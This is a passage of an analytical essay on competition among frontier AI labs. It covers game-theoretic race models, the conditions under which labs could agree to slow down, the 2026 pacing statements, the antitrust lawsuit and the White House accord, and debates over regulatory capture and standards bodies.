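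That upper limit rises with more teams, because a single unsafe team can win the race and at least one team is more likely to be unsafe. If each team had an independent 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe team would be 19 percent with two teams and 41 percent with five. A rule that removes small developers could reduce this danger if any of them could actually win by ignoring safety. However, Han and colleagues find that when the prize would take a long time to reach, more risk-taking can leave everyone better off.

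Polborn's later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), is also less favourable to having many labs. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they shift some of it from safety to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Unlike in Gan's model, a firm can exit without reducing the industry's total computing power.

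Once the number of firms passes a critical point, they keep racing to build advanced AI even though they can expect to lose by reaching it. Each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner, but the effect on safety also changes at that point. When there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work.

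This matters for cost-raising rules because they take resources from the firms that stay as well as removing others. That could reduce the danger in a crowded field, but with only two or three labs it might leave less money for safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both speed and safety. The illustrative audit costs too little to affect a frontier lab's safety budget much, but a large tax on computing might reduce it significantly. A rule that makes labs spend the money on safety work avoids much of this problem.

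### Players who fall behind

The main experimental evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). The experiment paired 338 online participants, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, each participant chose Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

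The company that had gone further won a prize, but it could then suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of Unsafe choices the company had made. For a company that always chose Unsafe, the chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Participants did not choose Unsafe significantly less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

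The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their opponents. In the most detailed analysis, a participant who was level in the race and had just played Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

Participants who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more than those who were ahead. If both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is weaker than the study's title suggests, because it only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and missed it in another. It also disappeared for participants who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe.

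Every race had two players, so the experiment does not show how the number of labs affects behaviour. A setback harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone. Volunteers playing for small rewards may behave differently from executives with boards, lawyers and safety teams.

If trailing developers take more risks, removing the small ones might make the field safer. But one of the remaining large labs would then be behind and under pressure to catch up, and its models would be far more capable than the small developers' models.

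### Removing the trailing developers

The labs in Gan's model are identical, so every exit removes an equal competitor. The contest formula can be used to estimate roughly what happens when a trailing lab exits. Suppose two labs are level, a third is ten months behind, and each carries a fixed amount of danger. The leaders' hurdle is 8.1 percent, compared with 8.3 percent if all three were level. If the third lab closes, the hurdle falls to 7.5 percent. Since losing an equal rival delayed the others by only about two months, losing this one would delay them by less. If the third lab is two years behind, the hurdle starts at 7.8 percent, and the lab's exit has an even smaller effect.

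Even a trailing developer with little chance of winning the race could put pressure on the leaders by publishing a cheap open-weight model, because they would have to keep improving their own models to justify their prices. If such developers shut down, a leading lab could earn more from its existing model and might release the next one later. But the higher profits could equally pay for faster research, and the leaders would still be competing with each other.

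Removing a trailing developer could also help if it was the most reckless one. In Polborn's model, the player most eager to win limits how safe everyone can be, and the others could agree on tighter restrictions if that player left. But every player in that model can match the frontier. A startup that neglects safety on a much weaker AI system may harm its customers, but it gives Anthropic little reason to neglect safety too.

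If small developers leave, the race may be between two evenly matched labs. If Anthropic and OpenAI are as close in capability as they are in revenue, neither has much of a lead to give up for safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when capabilities are known, two exactly equal leaders take no precautions regardless of how many other rivals they have, so removing the weaker labs would leave the race as dangerous as before.

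Two rivals do not always rush, however. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can release an AI system immediately or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, so both firms may release too soon, especially if their systems use similar methods, so that if one is safe the other is likely to be too. But when one firm's release would reveal whether its rival's system was also safe, each may wait for the other to take the risk. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late, and eventually both wait, as they would if they maximised their joint profits.

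The benefit of waiting depends on Choi and colleagues' assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after the first period and prevent further harm. A firm could not do that with an open-weight model, or with an AI system that had escaped its control. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which also models two firms, identifies conditions under which both race forever despite a shared risk of disaster, so slowing a two-firm race may require an agreement.

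When a revenue threshold lets followers catch up, its effect on the race depends on which followers it exempts. If a testing duty delays the leader but not the runner-up, the gap between them shrinks, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues the leader then cuts safety. If both are above the threshold, the duty delays them equally and the gap stays the same. An exempt third company might gain ground on them, but this would not affect the leader's safety until that company became the runner-up. A threshold that protects startups therefore need not make the leaders race harder, as long as it does not fall between the top two labs.

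A lab's exit substantially reduces the pressure on the leader only if the lab was a close rival. With only one lab left, Gan's hurdle falls to the discount rate, and the lab moves at the same pace as three labs under a common rule. None of the state laws costs nearly enough to drive out a close rival, since even a company with $500 million in revenue would pay only about $6.2 million a year in the earlier example. A flat charge of billions of dollars might remove the runner-up. But an American rule might not remove a close rival in China, and the surviving American lab would then still be racing that rival.

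## Whether fewer labs can agree to slow down more easily

Even if a few large labs would race as hard as many labs would, they might find it easier to agree to slow down. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, where each firm promises to keep its price high but can gain by secretly undercutting the others. A lab that breaks a promise to slow down can likewise take customers from rivals that keep theirs. If no court will enforce the promise, the labs need to notice a breach (detection), respond in a way that reduces the violator's profits (punishment), and care enough about future profits to be deterred (patience).

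### How patient the labs must be

Suppose N identical labs share a total profit of M in each period when they all go slowly. A lab that speeds up takes all of M for one period. The others then notice and speed up too, and competition reduces every lab's profit to zero from then on.

The discount factor, δ, measures patience. A lab with a δ of 0.9 values a dollar in the next period at 90 cents today. Keeping the promise earns M/N now, δM/N in the next period, δ²M/N in the one after that, and so on, which adds up to M/(N(1 − δ)). Breaking it earns M once. The promise therefore holds only if M/(N(1 − δ)) is at least M, or

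δ ≥ 1 − 1/N

To sustain an agreement, two labs need a discount factor of at least 0.5, three need 0.67 and six need 0.83, because each extra lab leaves the others with a smaller share to lose.

A period in this formula is the time it takes rivals to detect a breach and respond, so slow detection does the same damage as impatience. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each month that the agreement will collapse for some outside reason, such as a foreign breakthrough. Ignoring ordinary interest, the formula then gives:

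| Time to detect and respond | δ | Most labs that can keep the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.90 | 10 |
| 2 months | 0.81 | 5 |
| 3 months | 0.73 | 3 |
| 6 months | 0.53 | 2 |
| 12 months | 0.28 | None |

An agreement among five labs fails if they need three months to catch a lab that cheats. It would hold with only three labs, but it would also hold with all five if they caught the cheating a month sooner.

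The formula overstates how much the number of labs matters, because it assumes that a lab that cheats can take the entire market at once. More generally, if a lab earns C per period by cooperating, D by cheating and P after the agreement collapses, δ must be at least (D − C)/(D − P). In the earlier Cournot example, two firms that together act as a monopolist earn 12.5 each before fixed costs. A firm that cheats earns 14.1, and each firm earns 11.1 after the collapse, so δ must be at least 0.53. The minimum rises to 0.57 for three firms and 0.67 for six, a much smaller increase than the rise from 0.5 to 0.83 when a cheating firm can take the whole market.

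Both versions also assume that nobody knows when the race will end. If the labs knew the date, none would have a reason to keep its promise in the last period. Each would foresee this and cheat in the period before, and so on back to the start. A high enough δ makes the agreement possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if every lab expects the others to race, racing is still each lab's best response.

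### Experiments with small groups of firms

Experiments can show how often people reach the agreements that theory permits. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had volunteers run firms in Cournot markets, playing repeatedly in fixed groups of two, three, four or five. Pairs sometimes restrained their output to raise profits. Groups of three tended to produce about what the Cournot model predicts for firms that do not cooperate. Groups of four and five never colluded, and usually produced at least that much.

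In *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018) combined earlier experiments with two of their own and found that cooperation fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four.

The number of competitors matters less when they can talk to each other. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012), Fonseca and Normann compared groups of two, four, six and eight that competed on price, with and without being able to send messages. Communication raised profits in groups of every size, and medium-sized groups gained the most, presumably because pairs already did fairly well without it. So if labs could talk freely, cutting their number from six to three might do less to help them agree to slow down than the experiments without communication suggest.

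These volunteers agreed on a price or a quantity, and they could see the results of each round soon after it ended. A lab would have to judge whether a rival had slowed research done in private.

### Pausing at a safety threshold

The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh add a shared danger to the problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready for, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

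Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If both firms stay at the threshold instead of racing, each gives up some growth in profits, and whether they are willing to do so depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the growth they would both give up is worth more to them than safety, and they cannot stay at the threshold permanently.
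- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or stay at the threshold, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, a firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that always raced, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raised g to 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms at the threshold give up less growth.

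Talks could help most between the two limits, where both firms would rather stay at the threshold but neither can achieve that by slowing down alone. In the example, the danger is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If the leader slows while its rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, but slowing is the better choice if the rival will also slow down once it has caught up. Each firm needs to convince the other that it would stop, and the threat of a permanent race can then keep both from breaking that commitment.

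A pause can also come too late. If the leader is already far above the threshold, it prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and facing too much risk in the meantime.

The model so far assumes that each firm can see how capable the other is, but real labs have stronger internal models than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh let capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release, which gives a firm that cheats time to build a lead its rival cannot quickly erase. Between the two limits, restraint then survives only if the delay is short enough. With the example's numbers and a danger that is constant above the threshold, their formula implies that lowering the danger from 0.9 to 0.6 cuts the longest delay that restraint can survive to about a seventh. Labs that see only a moderate danger would need to know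 almost immediately what their rivals were building for restraint to last.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside the labs to report on unreleased models. This would make cheating on a slowdown agreement less attractive without removing any competitor. Their model has only two firms, so it cannot be used to estimate how much harder it would be for three to agree.

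### Trust and temptation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written when all three worked at OpenAI, list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. A lab is more willing to be careful if it:

- trusts the others to be careful too
- gains more when everyone is careful
- loses less if it is careful and the others are not
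- gains less by cutting corners while the others are careful
- loses more when everyone cuts corners

Suppose being careful earns a lab 10 if its rival is careful and nothing if its rival is not. Cutting corners earns it 12 against a careful rival and 4 against a careless one. The lab then does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. If customers start to avoid careless labs when a careful one is available, the 12 might fall to 8. The lab would then be careful if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If everyone also came to see an all-out race as more dangerous, so that the 4 fell to 1, any chance above one-third would be enough.

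The first condition is harder to meet when there are more labs. If one careless lab can spoil the agreement, and each rival has an independent 90 percent chance of being careful, a lab with two rivals can be 81 percent sure that both will be careful. With five rivals the figure is 59 percent, which is below the two-thirds in the example. But Askell and colleagues also warn that close competitors make cooperation harder, because a lab gains more by cutting corners when a small advantage would put it ahead. A rule that left two evenly matched labs would therefore make it easier for them to trust each other, but would also give each more reason to cheat.

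Repeated dealings help labs keep an agreement to slow down, since they can build trust early and retaliate later if one breaks it. But if AI progress is very fast, one breach could decide the race before the others can retaliate.

Experience in other industries suggests that outside enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's safety programme, with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Experts generally consider the institute more successful. A likely reason is that it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose sanctions.

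### The attempts of 2026

The leading AI labs were few enough in 2026 for their chiefs to meet in one room, and many of their employees wanted to slow down. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Meta's chief AI scientist and a senior Google DeepMind executive. The statement described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing such tools before the government got involved.

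On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Altman also said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). If such evaluators can see unreleased models and tell other labs what they find, they could shorten the delay Fudenberg and Koh worry about.

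Amodei expected antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, to be an obstacle. He wanted a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss pacing, and wrote that the government should mediate the talks "or at least enable" them. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and propose a different structure for safety talks.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs cite the employees' July statement as evidence of earlier coordination. They accept that each company may slow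 down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

Whatever the court decides, the suit gives labs a reason to avoid the kind of conversation that helped the volunteers in Fonseca and Normann's experiment. Having fewer labs makes this legal problem worse, because an agreement among the few leading suppliers leaves customers with little choice.

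The agreement that did follow left speed out. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (Musk's company) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in hacking, biology and chemistry.
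2. An internal team that checks those controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though it mentions that laws might come later. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

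Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much computing it uses to make models more capable, and still gains as much by arriving early. Audits might lead labs to do more safety research, but in Gan's model the labs would use part of the added safety to race faster. If every lab raised the share of its computing devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If a common rule also limited speed, the risk would fall to about 4 percent. A voluntary promise on speed would not hold either, since each lab would gain by breaking it.

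The accord also lacks most of what a lasting agreement needs. It requires outside audits, but Gan notes that companies do not have to publish the results, so rivals may learn nothing from them. It sets no penalties, and a lab that broke a private promise to slow down could still comply with all four layers.

The events of 2026 are evidence that a small field and public agreement among its leaders are not enough for a slowdown. They are weaker evidence that such a field could never agree to one, because the labs had only a few months, faced a lawsuit almost immediately and had no established way to check one another's research. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

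### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among the leading labs to slow down gives other labs time to catch up. Suppose the American labs are eight months ahead of their best Chinese competitor. If they pause while the competitor keeps its pace, their lead is gone in eight months. If they halve their speed, it lasts 16 months. The lead may last longer if the competitor relies partly on the leaders' published work or on training its models on the outputs of theirs, because slower leaders would give it less to copy.

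Outsiders can also make an agreement unprofitable. In the Cournot example, six competing firms each earn 2.04 before fixed costs. If five of them agree to act as one, each member earns 2.22, while the outsider earns 11.1. If only four join, each member earns 1.56, less than before the agreement, and each outsider earns 6.25. These figures leave out any benefit from avoiding a disaster, but they show why each firm would rather the others held back.

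An American cost-raising rule would leave a rival lab in China both in the race and among the labs that would have to agree to slow down. It could even strengthen that lab if American startups closed and their customers switched to its models.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may pause while its rival catches up, after which both stay at the threshold. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. But pausing works only if the Chinese lab would stop too, and American labs would probably find its unreleased models harder to inspect than one another's.

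A US antitrust waiver would not settle whether an agreement to slow down was legal elsewhere, and Constantin reports that companies have no equivalent body to ask in Europe.

### Prices, and rules that need no agreement

Labs that can agree on safety can also agree on prices. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups that had exchanged messages kept prices high even after the experimenters stopped the messaging, so a few meetings about safety might have lasting effects on competition. In the Cournot example, buyers pay 2.5 above cost when three firms compete and 5 above cost when the three act as one.

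Askell and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate on safety and still compete in research. Gan would treat agreements on research speed and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output, but adds that the model does not prove an antitrust exemption harmless. The two kinds of agreement can be hard to separate, because a lab that delays a better model may find it easier to keep charging for the old one. Having a government official at every meeting could help, as could a rule limiting the talks to unreleased models and their risks.

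A government rule that binds every lab avoids much of this difficulty, because the government does the punishing. Suppose a lab would gain $1 billion by breaking a legal limit on the pace of development, and inspectors would catch it half the time. Any fine above $2 billion would deter it, whether it had two rivals or fifty. The present state laws cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which would be far too low.

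Enforcement is cheaper with fewer labs, but the saving is small. Five inspectors for each lab, at the earlier figure of $460,000 per person, would cost $6.9 million a year for three labs and $69 million for thirty. The larger sum is less than eight hours of Anthropic's revenue. A government could also limit inspections to developers near the frontier, so it could enforce a common rule without driving anyone out of the market.

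It would still need other governments to adopt the same rule. No court can reliably make the United States or China keep a promise to slow down, so detection, punishment and patience matter again between governments. The number of parties would then be the number of governments, regardless of how many labs each regulates.

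## Whether large labs seek rules that exclude rivals

Governments need technical advice to write rules that bind every lab, and many of the people who can give it work for the labs. Companies therefore often help write the rules they will have to follow. Critics say the largest labs use this influence to keep rivals out.

### Capture and mixed motives

The economist George Stigler set out the best-known theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes his conclusion that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Each firm can gain a lot from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to organise against it. Firms may seek subsidies, fixed prices, or limits on new competitors and substitute products, which for closed AI models would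 include open-weight ones.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes a more ordinary way it happens, when lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate. An official who hears mainly from a few labs may sincerely come to believe that safe development means doing what those labs do.

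In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a coalition of "bootleggers and Baptists" behind American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, cast AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers. But one person can have both motives, as when an Anthropic employee fears the technology and also owns shares in the company.

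A supporter's motive does not determine a rule's effect. In the 1980s DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them while developing substitutes to sell, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Conversely, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to reduce pollution, but Ryan estimates that the new certification was worth $33 million to an established cement firm.

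### The charge against the large labs

The a16z op-ed alleges that the "true purpose" of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter startups. Its main evidence is the AI Safety and Security Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security created in April 2024. None of the board's 22 members represented a startup, and the smallest organisation represented was worth about $1 billion. The op-ed also notes that Microsoft questioned the security of Linux, a free operating system, when Linux threatened Microsoft's own product.

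The board is good evidence of unequal access to officials but poor evidence that rivals were excluded. It could only give advice, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees in January 2025.

According to Kahn, David Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate startups and open-source models. Sacks adds that a regulator would create long queues for testing and handicap the United States against China. This part of his argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives, because a queue would delay a startup just as much if everyone who had asked for the regulator was sincere.

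Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, makes this criticism in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published on September 13, 2026. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology advances, an arrangement Gomez calls a cartel. Cohere competes with those companies and a16z invests in startups, so these critics have commercial interests too.

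### The credit-rating comparison

Gomez's main historical example is bond rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) needed reliable ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. Gomez writes that the SEC designated three agencies, never published criteria for others to qualify, and still had only three 25 years later. The agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

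Most of this is accurate, but it simplifies the history, which the economist Lawrence White recounts in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010). The SEC approved four more agencies over those 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. The three original agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, were well established before the designation. They had begun charging bond issuers rather than investors in the early 1970s, so the SEC did not create that conflict of interest.

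The designation was still a barrier to new agencies, because the SEC's staff looked mainly for national recognition, which a new agency could hardly earn without being designated. Congress replaced this system with a formal registration process in 2006, and about ten agencies now hold the designation. The original three still account for roughly 95 percent of outstanding ratings. Removing the barrier after 30 years did little to reduce the concentration, which could mean either that the barrier had lasting effects or that it was never the main cause.

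Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P issued higher and less informative ratings. An agency paid by issuers has a reason to be lenient when those issuers can go to a competitor.

The comparison with rating agencies also fits AI auditors better than AI labs. The three agencies judged companies that sold bonds, much as auditors would judge companies that sell AI. They did not keep any company out of the bond market to protect its competitors. Their history is a warning against a closed list of auditors paid by the labs, and it suggests that a longer list would not be enough if labs could choose the most lenient auditor.

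Gomez's second example is closer to the alleged cartel because the manufacturers themselves benefited. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law that let them control who sold and serviced their cars, partly on the ground that modern cars were complex and safety-critical. In 2002 the European Commission replaced it with a stricter exemption that gave independent garages more access to repair work.

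### Two replies

Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in an August 2026 post addressed to the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, and Anthropic's support for tests that are stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones. He also argued that fair institutions can spread power, since courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

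Amodei's post overstates the exemptions when it says both bills completely exempted companies below a threshold of revenue or training cost. SB 53 still requires some reporting from small companies with very large models. But few startups could afford to train such a model, so his claim is true of nearly all of them.

The claim that these laws disadvantage frontier labs is harder to support, because Anthropic says SB 53 formalised what it already did. The law costs Anthropic almost nothing and exempts most of its rivals, so Anthropic's support for it is weak evidence that the company is either sacrificing its own interests or trying to exclude rivals.

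Anthropic's newer proposal is a better test because it would cost much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold, and for a government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks. The proposal is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The power would also apply to Anthropic, so the government could block one of the company's own launches.

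A compute threshold could still favour Anthropic. A threshold set at the level in the state laws would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026. A less efficient rival might need more compute than the threshold allows to build an equally capable model, and would then have to submit it for testing. Testing every sufficiently capable model, as Amodei proposed later in the debate over Kimi K3, would avoid this problem.

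Knowing a lab's motives would not settle the disagreement over capability thresholds. The a16z op-ed predicted that regulatory requirements would begin to apply to an open model once it became a competitive threat. Amodei's post supports testing open-weight models when they get closer to the frontier. These are nearly the same policy, because a model becomes more useful to both customers and attackers at about the same time. A lab trying to exclude rivals and a lab worried about biological weapons could both set the threshold there.

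Kahn replies to Sacks that regulated industries can remain competitive. Besides restaurants, Kahn points to cars, where most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and where regulation is not the main reason for concentration. But those rules mostly apply to people who use cars. Amodei chose aviation as a model, and the FAA's certification of new aircraft is closer to what he wants. Two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make most of the world's large airliners. The enormous cost of developing an airliner probably explains most of that concentration, but the example still shows that safety and competition do not always go together.

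### What the companies lobbied for

The companies' positions on bills are better evidence than what they say about each other. The table covers four disputes, including federal pre-emption, which would let federal law override state AI laws. A dash means the company made no prominent statement of its own.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed (letter to the bill's author, August 21, 2024) | Without naming the bill, asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU frameworks (letter to Newsom, August 12, 2025) | Expressed support when the governor signed it (December 2025) | Asked for it (submission to the White House, March 13, 2025) |
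| Anthropic | Asked for changes (letter, July 23, 2024), then judged that benefits probably exceeded costs (letter to Newsom, August 21, 2024) | Endorsed (statement, September 8, 2025) | A co-founder warned about fines on small companies (post, June 2025); the company later supported it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws (Amodei's newspaper article, June 5, 2025) |
| Google | Opposed (2024) | Belonged to a trade group that objected (2025) | — | Asked for it (submission to the White House, March 13, 2025) |
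| Meta | Opposed (2024) | Belonged to a trade group that objected (2025) | — | Reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban (June 2025) |
| a16z | Opposed (2024) | Argued that many state AI bills might be unconstitutional (essay, September 2025) | Helped fund a political group that campaigned against the bill's sponsor (November 2025) | Asked for it (2025) |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked for changes that would have made it easier to follow. The state laws that Anthropic later supported place most of their costs on companies like itself. Labs that mainly wanted to exclude rivals would be expected to support the most expensive bill and resist exemptions for small companies. A weaker version of the exclusion theory is still possible, since Hviid and Olczak's model implies that an incumbent wants a rule only just expensive enough to remove a rival. But SB 53 costs too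 little to remove one.

A simpler theory is that companies resist rules that cost them money. It fits what Google, Meta and OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, when they opposed or tried to soften state bills and sought one federal standard. It does not fit Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban or its request for tests that could block its own models. It also does not easily explain why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June 2026, as *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports. The three companies may have expected regulation anyway and wanted to influence it, or the growing dangers may have changed their minds.

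If Anthropic's concern about safety is sincere, one would expect it to accept some rules that hurt its business. Its record mostly fits that expectation, but its hesitation over SB 1047 fits less well. In his June essay, Amodei explains that the risks were still unclear in 2024, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. This is plausible, though a company that objected only to the cost could have given the same explanation.

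The record also gives some reason to doubt a16z's claim to be defending startups. The firm criticised state AI bills in general, even though California's bill exempted nearly all startups from its main duties. It may have feared that the exemptions would not last, or that 50 different state laws would follow. But a16z has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, so it has a financial interest in light rules for large labs.

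The incumbents don't act together either. In *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Gold (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wanted. In *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) expects rivalry between technology executives to prevent a cartel like OPEC. But disagreement among large companies doesn't prove that a proposal is harmless, because a rule can suit three incumbents and hurt a fourth.

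### Capture that weakens rules

Many researchers worry more about companies weakening AI rules than about companies asking for too many. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some policy goals too heavily. The last of these could include rules that suit incumbents.

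In the interviews, experts also described how companies gain influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which includes promoting arguments against regulation and steering attention towards or away from particular problems. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. Officials' deference to high-status companies and influence over the media were mentioned by seven experts each.

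These counts show which channels experts think of, not how often each one changes a law. The study also predates the labs' 2026 proposals for mandatory testing. But several remedies that Wei and colleagues recommend would help against either kind of capture: more technical expertise in government, funding for AI research that does not depend on industry, and better access to policymaking for civil society. With independent experts, an official could check a lab's claim that a rule is necessary or a startup's claim that the rule would ruin it.

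Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 249 instances of capture mechanisms. One of the arguments that companies and governments used most often to justify them was that regulation stifles innovation. That argument can be self-serving and still correct about a particular rule, as the evidence from app makers after the GDPR suggests.

### Who writes the standards

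Laws often leave details, such as what counts as a "qualified" auditor or "reasonable" testing, to technical standards. In the EU, private standards organisations are writing the detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee responsible came from companies or consultancies. Sending an engineer to years of meetings is a fixed cost that large companies can more easily afford.

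Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, partly to support industry standards (The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety*, 2023). In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed a stronger body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Independent technical experts would test models, industry would pay, and the federal government would supervise (Claims Journal, 2026). OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026).

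By late September the plan no longer included government oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. The fullest account, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports that the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private body, but the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objected. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. Opposition to new regulation therefore helped produce a version with less public control over the incumbents.

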